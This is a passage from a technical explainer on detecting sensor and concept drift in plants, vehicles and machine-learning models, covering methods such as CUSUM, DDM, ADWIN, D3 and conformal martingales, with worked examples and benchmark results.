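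In simulations of a building's air-handling unit, a biased sensor's readings stayed within their usual range, but their correlation with another temperature changed. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) used year-long records in which the supply-air sensor read 2 or 4 °C too high or too low. A check based on the energy balance of the air upstream did no better than chance (AUC 0.33 to 0.53). However, the correlation between the supply-air temperature and the temperature of the mixed air upstream changed from −0.33 to −0.74 when the sensor read 2 °C high, and to +0.86 when it read 2 °C low. In summer this correlation fell close to zero, so even this sign was absent for part of the year. The paper also cites an earlier simulation in which a biased room sensor showed up in the position of the cooling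 valve.

Flights with real drones show that a controller can hide mechanical damage as well. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) trimmed the propeller blades of a four-rotor drone and made 247 flights with no damage, 10 per cent damage or 15 per cent damage. At 10 per cent, the drone followed almost the same path as an undamaged one, so anyone watching only the flight path would have had little warning of what further damage would do. At 15 per cent it occasionally went out of control in demanding conditions, and near 30 per cent it did so consistently.

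Van Beers and colleagues found more evidence in the rotor speeds. They calculated how closely each speed measurement resembled the one before it, a quantity that tends to rise as a system recovers more slowly from disturbances. A randomly chosen value from a flight with 10 per cent damage exceeded one from an undamaged flight 59 per cent of the time, rising to 76 per cent at 15 per cent damage. The 59 per cent result is statistically clear over many flights, but for a single comparison it is not much better than chance. The measure also needs a record of normal flight for reference, and it does not show the source of the instability or how close the drone is to losing control.

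Some hidden drift does little harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated the ventilation of 20 building zones over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller increased the airflow in any zone whose carbon dioxide reading had reached 1,000 parts per million. An ideal controller followed the same rule but used the true concentration. Both faced the same occupants, weather and disturbances, so any difference between them came from the sensors.

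| Sensor drift, relative to its nominal level | Decisions that differed from the ideal controller's |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21% |
| Nominal | 2.60% |
| 4 times nominal | 4.45% |
| 8 times nominal | 7.00% |

At eight times the nominal drift, the share of time above 1,000 parts per million differed from the ideal controller's by only 0.2 percentage points. Energy use was about 0.3 per cent higher, and comfort was 0.08 points lower on a 100-point scale. Unnecessary boosts made up 4.1 per cent of decisions and missed boosts 2.9 per cent, so their effects partly cancelled. Many of the disagreements probably occurred close to the threshold, where either decision makes little difference. The air also responds too slowly for a single wrong decision to matter much.

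This drift was therefore harmless as well as hidden, but the result depends on the set-up. The building is synthetic, with parameters not taken from a real one, and the controller applies a single threshold. The drift is a random walk with a mean of zero, so each sensor's offset changes in small random steps with no preferred direction. A constant offset, like the one in the tank, would bias every decision in the same direction, and Saad Saoud expects it could do more damage.

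### Daily and seasonal variation

The rise in heater power is hard to see because room temperature also affects heater power. Suppose the room around the tank varies between 15 and 25 °C over the year. Heater power then varies by up to 12.5 per cent in either direction, and a room 2 °C colder than usual raises it by exactly as much as the faulty sensor does.

Bridges show a similar effect at full scale. Engineers check for damage by measuring the frequencies at which a bridge naturally vibrates, because these depend on its stiffness. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) compares two surveys of one bridge made at temperatures more than 20 °C apart. The bridge vibrated sideways at 4 Hz in the colder survey and at about 5 Hz in the summer one. Temperature is the likely cause, according to the paper, though two surveys cannot establish a regular seasonal pattern.

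Dar, Tufan and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sensor Data Fusion and Roving Sensor Network Framework*, note that a bridge's overall frequencies are generally insensitive to local changes in stiffness and that daily temperature differences can hide small shifts. *Fiber-Optic Sensor-Based Structural Health Monitoring with Machine Learning*, a review, adds that environmental variation can cause false alarms as well as mask damage. Raising the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms would make the system miss more damage.

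The gradual loss of output as a solar panel ages can take a long time to distinguish from seasonal changes. *AI-Powered Dynamic Fault Detection and Performance Assessment in Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) puts the typical loss at 0.5 per cent a year. Suppose the seasons move output by 5 per cent either side of its average along a sine curve. At its steepest, the seasonal change is 2π · 5/365, or 0.086 per cent a day, which is 63 times the daily loss from ageing. An ageing panel would therefore appear to improve for months at a time.

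Engineers can remove most of the seasonal effect by comparing each date with the same date a year later. They then take the centre of the distribution of yearly changes as the rate of ageing. This requires at least two years of data. The solar study had less, so it used the median of ten published rates. Windows that cover whole years also cancel seasonal variation, so they can isolate a trend but miss recurring drift, as in the sine-wave example of Hinder, Artelt and Hammer. One unusually cloudy year could still outweigh a loss of half a per cent.

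Periodic changes can also escape monitors that track prediction error. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained neural networks to predict the next sensor readings of four simulated walking robots from their current readings and commands, then corrupted the velocity readings and ran several detectors on the prediction error. When the corruption grew linearly, the detectors went from almost never catching it to almost always catching it as its rate passed a threshold. When the corruption followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, no detector caught it at any strength.

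Hong attributes the failure to detect the sine-wave drift to positive and negative deviations that cancel over each cycle. But the two drift patterns also differ greatly in size. At a strength of 0.01, the straight-line drift reaches an offset of 7 by the end of an episode, while the sine wave never exceeds 0.01. Cancellation also does not explain why a detector that checked individual errors without averaging them found nothing. Periodic corruption of up to 0.5 did go unnoticed, but some of the difference in detection between the two patterns comes from the size of the drift rather than its shape.

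### References that move with the drift

Many detectors compare recent data with a reference window, a stored stretch of past data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes between a fixed reference, which stays at a period before the drift, and a moving one, which always covers the data just before the current window. Khan and Sadaoui note that small windows suit sudden drift but may not capture gradual change. A short calculation shows how completely a slow drift can escape detection.

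Suppose a sensor's readings have independent noise with standard deviation σ = 1, and their mean rises by s = 0.001 per sample. Two adjacent windows of w samples have centres w samples apart, so once both windows lie within the period of drift, their means differ by sw on average. The standard error of this difference is σ√(2/w). With w = 50, the average difference is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.2. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off in 0.36 per cent of such comparisons, compared with 0.27 per cent if there were no drift.

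Waiting does not help, because both windows move up the ramp together. After 10,000 samples the mean has risen by ten standard deviations, but adjacent windows still differ by only 0.05. For the average difference to reach z standard errors, the windows must be long enough that

sw = zσ√(2/w), and therefore w³ = 2z²σ²/s².

For z = 3 this gives w ≈ 262, so the two windows together cover about 524 samples. A ramp ten times slower would require windows of about 1,216 samples each.

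With a fixed reference, the difference keeps growing. Suppose engineers have measured the original mean so precisely that its error is negligible. The mean of a current window of 50 samples then has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14, so the difference must reach 0.42 to equal three standard errors. Because the window's centre lies 25 samples in the past, this happens about 450 samples after the ramp begins. All these figures would be larger for readings taken every second, because successive readings are similar and each adds less information.

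No window length works for every drift. Hinder and colleagues explain that 100 samples may be enough for one stream while 10,000 are too few for another, and that the number needed grows without limit as the shift gets smaller. They therefore focus on controlling false alarms and accept that a detector will miss some mild drifts.

If a detector's reference is fixed in January, July's data will differ from it even if the equipment is sound. *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025) reports that detectors for a robot suspended on cables recognised only about half of normal operation as normal, because they could not adjust to drift. A method that updated itself during calm periods recognised 95.4 per cent on average. Operators have good reason to prefer a detector that updates, since few would tolerate one that raises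 false alarms half the time.

But a model that keeps updating can absorb a fault just as a moving window can. Suppose it predicts the next reading as m, then corrects m by a fraction λ of the error. On a steady ramp, m soon rises by s per sample too, so the correction λ · error must equal s and the error settles at s/λ. With λ = 0.02 and the ramp above, the average error stays at 0.05, the same as for adjacent windows of 50 samples. The model's predictions remain good, which may be all its users need, but a maintenance crew that relies on prediction errors to reveal wear would see almost nothing.

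Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, tested a set of detectors that includes a tracker of this type on simulated readings from a tank and a heated vessel. The detectors missed 108 of the 2,942 injected events, and none of them responded to 61 of those 108. These silent misses were mainly slow process changes and drifts. With Klymenko's settings, the tracker corrects about 4.4 per cent of its error at each reading once it has settled, so the slowest injected drift, 0.02 noise standard deviations per sample, leaves an average error of only about 0.46 standard deviations. To limit this effect, the method can keep its earlier baseline for up to 240 samples after it dismisses a possible alarm, which allows a slow change to add up.

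A detector that accepts frequent patterns as normal may learn to accept a recurring fault. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) tries to prevent this by activating each normal pattern only during the periods to which it belongs.

Longer windows and stricter alarm rules reduce some of these errors, but they also delay detection, and the equipment may fail first. At one intermediate drift rate, one of Hong's robots, a one-legged hopper, fell on average 25 steps after the drift began. The detectors needed about 50 steps of new data, so none of them raised an alarm before the fall. The hopper also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, so an unstable controller explains part of the result.

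## Detecting drift from prediction errors

Hong's detectors all monitored prediction errors, which is the most widely studied way to detect drift, according to Khan and Sadaoui. When the label for a prediction arrives, a program records e = 1 if the prediction was wrong and e = 0 if it was right. For a numerical prediction, it can record the size of the error instead. The detector then tests whether errors have become more frequent or larger.

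In the general procedure, a model trained on labelled data predicts the label of each new sample. Once the true label is known, the detector updates a statistic calculated from the prediction errors and compares it with a threshold. If the statistic crosses the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the model retrains on recent data. Many detectors also have a lower warning threshold, at which they start storing data for retraining. Because the detector uses only the errors, it works with either a decision tree or a neural network, but it can't detect a change that doesn't affect the errors.

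Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that a detector should respond only to increases in error, because only these call for action. In a plant, a decrease can matter too. In the case of the crew that inspected only flagged machines, a drifting sensor caused the decrease.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection. It adds up the amounts by which the errors exceed their usual level:

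g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + e(t) − μ − δ), starting from g(0) = 0.

Here μ is the normal error rate and δ is an allowance for increases too small to matter. The total g(t) keeps falling back to zero while the model works normally, but it climbs if the error rate rises by more than δ. The detector raises an alarm when g(t) reaches a threshold λ.

Page-Hinkley, a variant of the same test, replaces μ with the average ē(i) of all errors up to that point and lets the total go below zero:

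m(t) = Σ (e(i) − ē(i) − δ), summed over i = 1, …, t.

It raises an alarm when m(t) exceeds its lowest value so far by λ. If both tests used the same reference level, they would raise the same alarms, because the height of m(t) above this minimum rises and falls just as g(t) does. The running average removes the need to know μ in advance, but it also rises during a slow drift.

Suppose a model that detects pump faults is normally wrong 20 per cent of the time, and an engineer sets δ = 0.3 and λ = 2. Each wrong prediction adds 0.5 to the CUSUM total, and each correct one subtracts 0.5, though the total never falls below zero. Only the second and seventh of the first ten predictions are wrong. Each raises the total to 0.5, and the next correct prediction returns it to zero. A drift then begins at prediction 11.

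| Prediction | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The alarm comes at prediction 20, the tenth after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have come at prediction 14, but a threshold of 0.5 would have caused a false alarm at prediction 2.

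### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It compares the current error rate with the best the model has achieved. After i predictions, let p(i) be the share that were wrong. Its standard deviation is

s(i) = √(p(i) · (1 − p(i)) / i).

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p(i) + s(i) ≥ p_min + 2·s_min and declares a drift when p(i) + s(i) ≥ p_min + 3·s_min. The model then retrains from scratch on the examples that arrived since the warning. If the error falls again before reaching the drift threshold, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. The method needs at least 30 examples because it approximates the binomial distribution by a normal one.

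Gama and colleagues tested the Drift Detection Method (DDM) on records from the electricity market of New South Wales, where the task was to predict whether the price would rise or fall. A decision tree trained on all the past data was wrong 18.7 per cent of the time on the last day. A tree trained on the period DDM chose was wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, matching the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates. This shows that DDM chose useful training data, but it does not show that its alarms were correct, because nobody knew when or whether the market had drifted.

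DDM detects drift more slowly as its history grows, because p(i) averages over every prediction since the last reset. Suppose the error rate has been 20 per cent and jumps to 40 per cent. If DDM's best level is the one just before the jump, it declares a drift about 150 predictions after the jump when the history is 1,000 predictions long, and about 1,280 after it when the history is 100,000 long. A later variant, RDDM, discards old samples to limit this effect, and Khan and Sadaoui report that it detects more drifts than DDM, and earlier.

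A lucky start causes the opposite problem, false alarms. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a 21 per cent chance of getting its first 30 predictions right. p_min and s_min are then both zero, and the next mistake triggers an alarm. Gama and colleagues took the absence of alarms on one set of census data as evidence that DDM resists false alarms, but Oda found no setting that prevented false alarms on stable artificial streams.

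### ADWIN

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, chooses the length of its own window. It stores recent errors and, after each new one, does the following:

1. It divides the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, and tries many positions for the split.
2. It calculates the average error in each part.
3. If the two averages differ by more than ε at any split, it signals a drift and drops the older data.
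4. Otherwise, it keeps everything and the window grows.

With n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n, the permitted difference is

ε = √(ln(4n/c) / (2m)),

where c sets the strictness of the test and a smaller value means fewer false alarms. With c = 0.002, 1,000 old values and 100 new ones, ε is 0.28, so a rise from 20 to 40 per cent would not yet count. It would count after about 225 new predictions. After a history of 100,000 predictions, the figure is still only about 240, because ADWIN compares the new errors with the old ones and does not mix them into one average as DDM does. Common implementations use a tighter formula that takes the variance into account, so they usually react sooner.

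Checking every split gets expensive as the window grows. Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *gridcp*, present software that checks only a few splits, closely spaced near the present and further apart in the past. The number of splits grows with the logarithm of the stream's length. One of its tests is also called CUSUM, but it differs from Page's running total. For a given split, it is the difference between the two averages multiplied by √m. Multiplying ADWIN's condition by √m gives

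√m · |difference| > √(½ · ln(4n/c)),

so ADWIN applies this second kind of CUSUM with a threshold that rises slowly as the window grows. There is a reason for the rise. According to Moen and colleagues, a detector that must keep its overall probability of a false alarm low on an endless stream typically needs a threshold that grows with time, whereas a constant one is often enough to control the average time between false alarms.

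### Setting the threshold

The pump example shows what a higher threshold costs. If errors are independent, the average time until the CUSUM total first reaches λ follows from the theory of random walks. Let p be the error rate, q = 1 − p, r = q/p, and h = 2λ the number of upward steps needed. The average number of predictions is

[r(r^h − 1)/(r − 1) − h] / (q − p).

With p = 0.2, this gives the average wait for a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length. With a higher p, it gives the average detection delay if the total starts at zero.

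| Threshold λ | Predictions until a false alarm | Delay if errors rise to 40% | Delay if errors rise to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 560 | 41 | 12 |
| 3 | 9,090 | 126 | 21 |
| 4 | 145,620 | 329 | 30 |

Raising λ is worthwhile for the large drift, since each step makes false alarms about 16 times rarer and adds about nine predictions to the delay. With the smaller drift, the error rate is 40 per cent, which is still below μ + δ = 0.5, so the total tends to fall and the test raises an alarm only after a chance run of mistakes. A smaller δ would allow the test to detect this drift sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

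An engineer who knows how many false alarms a crew will tolerate can set the threshold λ to match. Moen and colleagues automate this by simulating many streams without drift and choosing the threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate. They note that River, a widely used library that includes ADWIN and Page-Hinkley, has no such calibration.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, question whether drift detectors should aim to balance delay against false alarms. Retraining a model after a very slight drift may discard useful knowledge and make it less accurate, so even a perfect detector does not necessarily give the best predictions. They also prove that the best threshold that changes over time does at least as well as the best fixed one, which is expected because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one. The theorem does not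 show that an algorithm can find the right changes while the data are still arriving.

One algorithm adjusts a drift detector's threshold after each alarm by running three models side by side on the next few batches of data. The first model has adapted to the batch before the alarm, the second has adapted to the current batch, and the third has not adapted. If the first is the most accurate, the alarm probably came late, and the algorithm makes the detector more sensitive. If the second is the most accurate, the threshold stays the same. If the third is the most accurate, the algorithm treats the alarm as false and makes the detector less sensitive.

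On a set of airline data, this reduced the alarms of a detector called HDDM-W from 36 to 3. It also raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 48.7 to 58.3 per cent when the classifier kept learning from every batch, but only from 48.6 to 49.9 per cent when it learned just after alarms. Most other combinations of detector and dataset also improved, but some got worse, which Lu and colleagues attribute to chance during the short comparison.

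The method suits an operator who wants accurate predictions better than it suits a maintenance crew. If a worn part triggered an alarm before it harmed the predictions, the alarm would count as false and make the detector less sensitive to further wear. The comparison also needs several more batches of labels after the alarm.

### The benchmarks of 2026

Iovine and colleagues first repeated the test protocols of earlier studies and found that the ranking of detectors depended on the model being monitored. They used an artificial stream with gradual drift and three learners: naive Bayes, which treats each input as separate evidence; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive version of that tree. They scored each detector by its mean time ratio, which is the average time between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of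 drifts detected.

| Learner | Detector | Predictions between false alarms | Delay | Drifts missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% | 29.6 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% | 14.2 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% | 40.4 |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% | 14.4 |
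| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% | 22.9 |

DDM scored twice as high as CUSUM with naive Bayes, but CUSUM scored almost 37 times as high as DDM with the Hoeffding tree. The scoring method contributes to this inconsistency. With naive Bayes, DDM scored higher despite missing 70 per cent of the drifts, because it raised so few false alarms. The published figures are also consistent with a stream of only nine drifts, in which case one more or one fewer detection would change the scores noticeably.

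For their main benchmark, Iovine and colleagues therefore used one simple learner, which divides the range of inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent class in each cell. Its nine configurations differ in the fineness of the grid and the length of the memory. They ran ten detectors at default settings on 16 datasets, including the INSECTS streams. The first alarm within a set time after a drift began counted as correct, and later alarms in that period were ignored. The overall score is the product of the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that were correct, and a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the delay approaches the limit.

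The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the largest share of drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slower.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (June 2026), Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift and then inserted one drift at a random point. They compared 14 detectors, mostly with a Hoeffding tree, and ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and drift. They chose each detector's settings for a dataset using only the other six.

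They inserted four types of drift. Feature filtering causes virtual drift by removing all samples in which one input exceeds its median. A label swap causes real drift by giving one class the label of another. Feature permutation rearranges the inputs, as if a technician had reconnected the sensors in the wrong order. A class prior change makes one class rarer. The table gives average F1 scores for abrupt drift. The F1 score here combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts detected. SEED and STEPD, the two most consistent detectors, compare recent results with older ones.

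| Drift type | SEED | STEPD | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature filtering | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feature permutation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Class prior | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Label swap | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

These scores are low even for the best detectors. They all had trouble detecting filtering, probably because the remaining samples still follow the relation the tree learned, so its errors may not rise much.

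Gradual drift was harder to detect in both benchmarks. The agreement is more convincing because their time limits differ. Iovine and colleagues measure the limit from the start of the drift, which could penalise detectors that need to see most of a slow transition. Cerqueira and colleagues accept an alarm at any time during the transition or for a set period after it, yet detectors still scored lower on gradual drift. ADWIN detected 47 per cent of abrupt label swaps but 27 per cent of gradual ones. DDM detected 21 per cent of abrupt swaps and 78 per cent of gradual ones, but only 6 per cent of its alarms on gradual swaps were correct.

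Page-Hinkley had competitive overall scores in the November benchmark but was among the worst in the June one. Cerqueira and colleagues suspect a fundamental limitation, because tuning did not fix the problem. The settings they tried may explain part of the failure. In common implementations, Page-Hinkley multiplies its total by a factor α at every step, so when each error adds at most 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − α). For three of the six values of α they tried, this limit is 10 or less, so the detector could never raise an alarm, even at the lowest threshold they tried, which was 30. However, the detector also did badly at its default settings.

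The choice of learner affects some drift detectors more than others. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the label swap on one dataset with five learners and concluded that the ranking of detectors largely held. SEED and STEPD did stay near the top, but Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, a method that combines many models. CUSUM was ahead of DDM with three learners and behind it with two. An engineer therefore has reason to test a detector with the model it will monitor.

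### How physical systems differ from the test streams

One of the seven datasets in the June benchmark is the San Diego gas-sensor record. Shuffling the record removed the drift caused by three years of sensor ageing, and an artificial change replaced it. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling removes all structure in time, including the seasons. They also left out incremental drift, such as steady wear. Iovine and colleagues included the INSECTS streams, and in some of these the temperature rises slowly, but the data in them are also in an artificial order.

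The detectors' formulas rely on errors being close to independent, as they are when the data have no structure in time. In a plant, one unusual condition can cause a run of errors. Suppose the pump model makes four predictions in each operating state and gets either all four right or all four wrong. Its error rate is still 20 per cent, but a single bad state now adds 2 to the CUSUM total and sets off an alarm at λ = 2. The average wait for a false alarm falls from 560 predictions to 20. To calibrate such a detector, an engineer needs data from a long stretch of normal operation, kept in their original order.

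In both benchmarks, the label also arrives right after each prediction, and the model's predictions do not affect the test streams. In a plant, labels may be late or missing, and the actions of operators and controllers affect which errors appear.

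## Detecting drift without labels

When labels are late or missing, engineers can still monitor whether the model's inputs look as they did before and whether the equipment still responds to commands in the same way.

### Comparing old and recent inputs

A two-sample test compares a reference window with a window of recent data and estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single sensor. For every value x, it calculates the share of readings below x in each window, F_old(x) and F_new(x). Its statistic is the largest gap between the two:

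d = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|, taken over all x.

Suppose 40 per cent of last month's pressure readings are below 5 bar, compared with 15 per cent of this week's, and no other threshold gives a larger difference. Then d = 0.25. With 100 independent readings in each window and no drift, d exceeds 0.19 in only about 5 per cent of comparisons, so a d of 0.25 would count as a change.

The test is harder to use with many sensors. Testing each of the trenching vehicle's 650 data tags at the 5 per cent level would produce about 32 false alarms per comparison. Dividing the 5 per cent among all the tags solves this, but the gap for any one tag must then reach about 0.32 to raise an alarm, so the test would miss the change in pressure.

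In their 2023 survey, Hinder and colleagues also describe a test that handles all the sensors together, based on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a function k that is close to 1 for two similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is

(average k within the old window) + (average k within the new window) − 2 · (average k between the windows).

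If both windows come from the same distribution, samples resemble those in the other window about as much as those in their own, and the statistic is close to zero. To see how large a value chance can produce, a program shuffles the samples between the windows many times and recalculates the statistic after each shuffle. Shuffling treats the samples as independent, so the test may raise false alarms on slowly varying readings such as a tank's temperature.

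Hinder and colleagues compared several methods on artificial streams of 750 samples, usually with one abrupt drift and five variables, only two of which drifted. When the drift changed only the correlation between those two, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each variable separately did little better than chance. Adding variables that did not drift also made these tests worse, because some variables appeared, by chance, to have changed.

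The MMD test could detect changes in correlation, but it worked much better when the boundary between the windows fell exactly at the drift. A badly placed boundary can hide a recurring drift completely, as in the earlier sine wave example. Hinder and colleagues therefore recommend methods that either search for a good boundary or need none because they test directly whether the data depend on time. The second approach usually requires more data.

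### Training a classifier to tell old from new

If a classifier can tell recent samples from older ones, the distribution must have changed. Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*, turned this idea into a detector called D3. It works as follows:

1. It fills a window with w old samples and ρw new ones.
2. It marks the old samples 0 and the new ones 1, and trains a logistic regression to predict the mark from the inputs.
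3. It calculates the classifier's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation).
4. If the AUC reaches a threshold τ, it signals a drift and discards the w oldest samples. Otherwise it discards only the ρw oldest, and in both cases it waits for the window to fill again.

The default settings are w = 100, ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.70, so D3 compares ten new samples with 100 old ones. With so few new samples, the AUC is noisy. Even a scoring rule fixed in advance would reach an AUC of 0.70 about 2 per cent of the time without drift. D3 repeats the check every ten samples, so such a rule would raise a false alarm roughly every 500 samples.

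Gözüaçık and colleagues measured the accuracy of a decision tree that restarted after each alarm. On the electricity-price data that Gama and colleagues had used, the tree was right 86.7 per cent of the time with D3, 81.3 per cent with ADWIN and 79.3 per cent with DDM. D3 had the best average rank over eight datasets, although ADWIN beat it on three of the four artificial ones. However, they chose D3's default settings after trying many on these same datasets, while the other detectors ran with their usual settings.

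As with DDM, high accuracy does not prove that the alarms were correct. If neighbouring samples tend to have the same label, a model that restarts often can do well whatever triggers the restarts. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) therefore tests a model that restarts at fixed intervals alongside D3, chosen for its results in a recent benchmark.

The type of classifier determines which changes D3 can detect. Logistic regression separates groups with a flat boundary, and in Hinder and colleagues' experiments it performed at about chance level when only correlations had changed. A nearest-neighbour classifier did best on one of those datasets but worst on data that had simply shifted. An engineer therefore needs some idea of the likely drift before choosing the classifier.

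### Invisible and harmless changes

No monitor that uses only the inputs can detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so does any statistic calculated from them, and an alarm is no more likely after the drift than before it. Gözüaçık and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that D3 also raises unnecessary alarms when the inputs change but their relation to the label does not.

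The two invented cases of the trenching vehicle show both problems. With two windows of 100 independent readings each, the share of dense sand on the new route would be higher by almost five standard errors. This would trigger an alarm, even though a model that gives the correct risk for each soil would still be correct. The worn nozzles would not change the inputs, so the monitor would have nothing to detect.

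Monitoring more quantities can help. In the water tank with the faulty sensor, for example, a monitor that also receives heater power could detect the change if room temperature does not hide it.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A monitor that runs one ordinary test after another on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm. Conformal test martingales limit the probability that this ever happens. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in terms of a gambler who bets that the data have changed.

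The method first gives each sample a nonconformity score, which measures how strange the sample is compared with the training data. A conformal p-value then places the score of a new sample among the scores v₁, …, vₙ of n calibration samples from normal operation:

p = (number of calibration scores above the new one + u) / (n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. (If other scores tie with the new one, the formula adds u for each of them too.) With 99 calibration samples, three of which are stranger than the new one, p lies between 0.03 and 0.04. If nothing has changed, every position in the ranking is equally likely, so p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

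An alarm at every p-value below 0.01 would be false 1 per cent of the time. For a camera that takes 20 images a second, that is a false alarm every five seconds on average. The martingale combines the p-values instead. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each sample by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

choosing ε beforehand as −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 the factor is 1.5 − p, which makes money when p is small. The average of h over all values of p from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so if nothing has changed, the gambler can expect no profit.

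In the following invented run the gambler always bets on small p-values, and a sensor begins to drift at reading 4.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Factor | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
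| Wealth | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 2.14 | 3.06 | 4.57 | 6.62 | 9.73 | 13.62 | 20.16 |

With a threshold of c = 20, the alarm comes at reading 12, the ninth after the change. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching c without drift is at most 1/c, here 5 per cent. This is because the gambler's average wealth over many possible histories stays at 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching 20. If more than one history in 20 reached that level, the average would be above 1. A threshold of 100 would lower this limit to 1 per cent and, at the same rate of growth, delay the alarm by five readings.

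This guarantee is stronger than that of CUSUM, which controls only the average time between false alarms. But it covers only false alarms, and the martingale still responds to harmless changes in the inputs. Prinster and colleagues propose a weighted version that adapts to mild changes and helps diagnose the type of drift.

### The choice of reference data

In the classical method, each new sample joins the reference data, so the reference gradually absorbs a drift, much as a moving window does. A fixed reference avoids this, but it makes the p-values depend on each other. For example, if the reference readings happen to be low, all later readings tend to look high, and a gambler can profit from that even when there is no drift.

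Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculated this dependence exactly. With n calibration samples, a new one can take n + 1 positions in the ranking. Without drift, the probability that sample t takes position j is

(1 + number of earlier samples in position j) / (n + t).

With nine calibration samples, each position starts with a probability of 10 per cent. If the first three new samples all take the top position, the probability that the fourth will too is 4/13, or 31 per cent. The guarantee still holds for bets that use these probabilities.

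Kuang and Xia also show that bets on whether readings have become higher or lower miss some changes. If a sensor's noise doubles but its mean stays the same, the additional high readings cancel out the additional low ones. Kuang and Xia therefore add a bet on whether readings fall far from the middle of the calibration data, and divide the gambler's money between the two bets.

An earlier fixed-reference method by Shaer and colleagues charges the gambler a small tax on every bet to allow for errors in the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration samples and a standard error bound at 95 per cent confidence, the gambler makes money only if the p-values average more than about 0.04 away from 0.5. The tax also reduces the gambler's wealth while there is no shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) found that the method's median detection delay became roughly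 nine times longer when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples.

Liu and colleagues' method divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so that one of them starts just after the drift and has lost nothing beforehand. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, it detected shifts two to five times faster than older martingales. They also prove that some slowing is unavoidable, because the delay of any method with this kind of guarantee must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the quiet period. Their experiments used artificial data and digitally corrupted photographs, so they do not show how well the method works on the slow, correlated readings of a plant.

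### A monitor for a braking car

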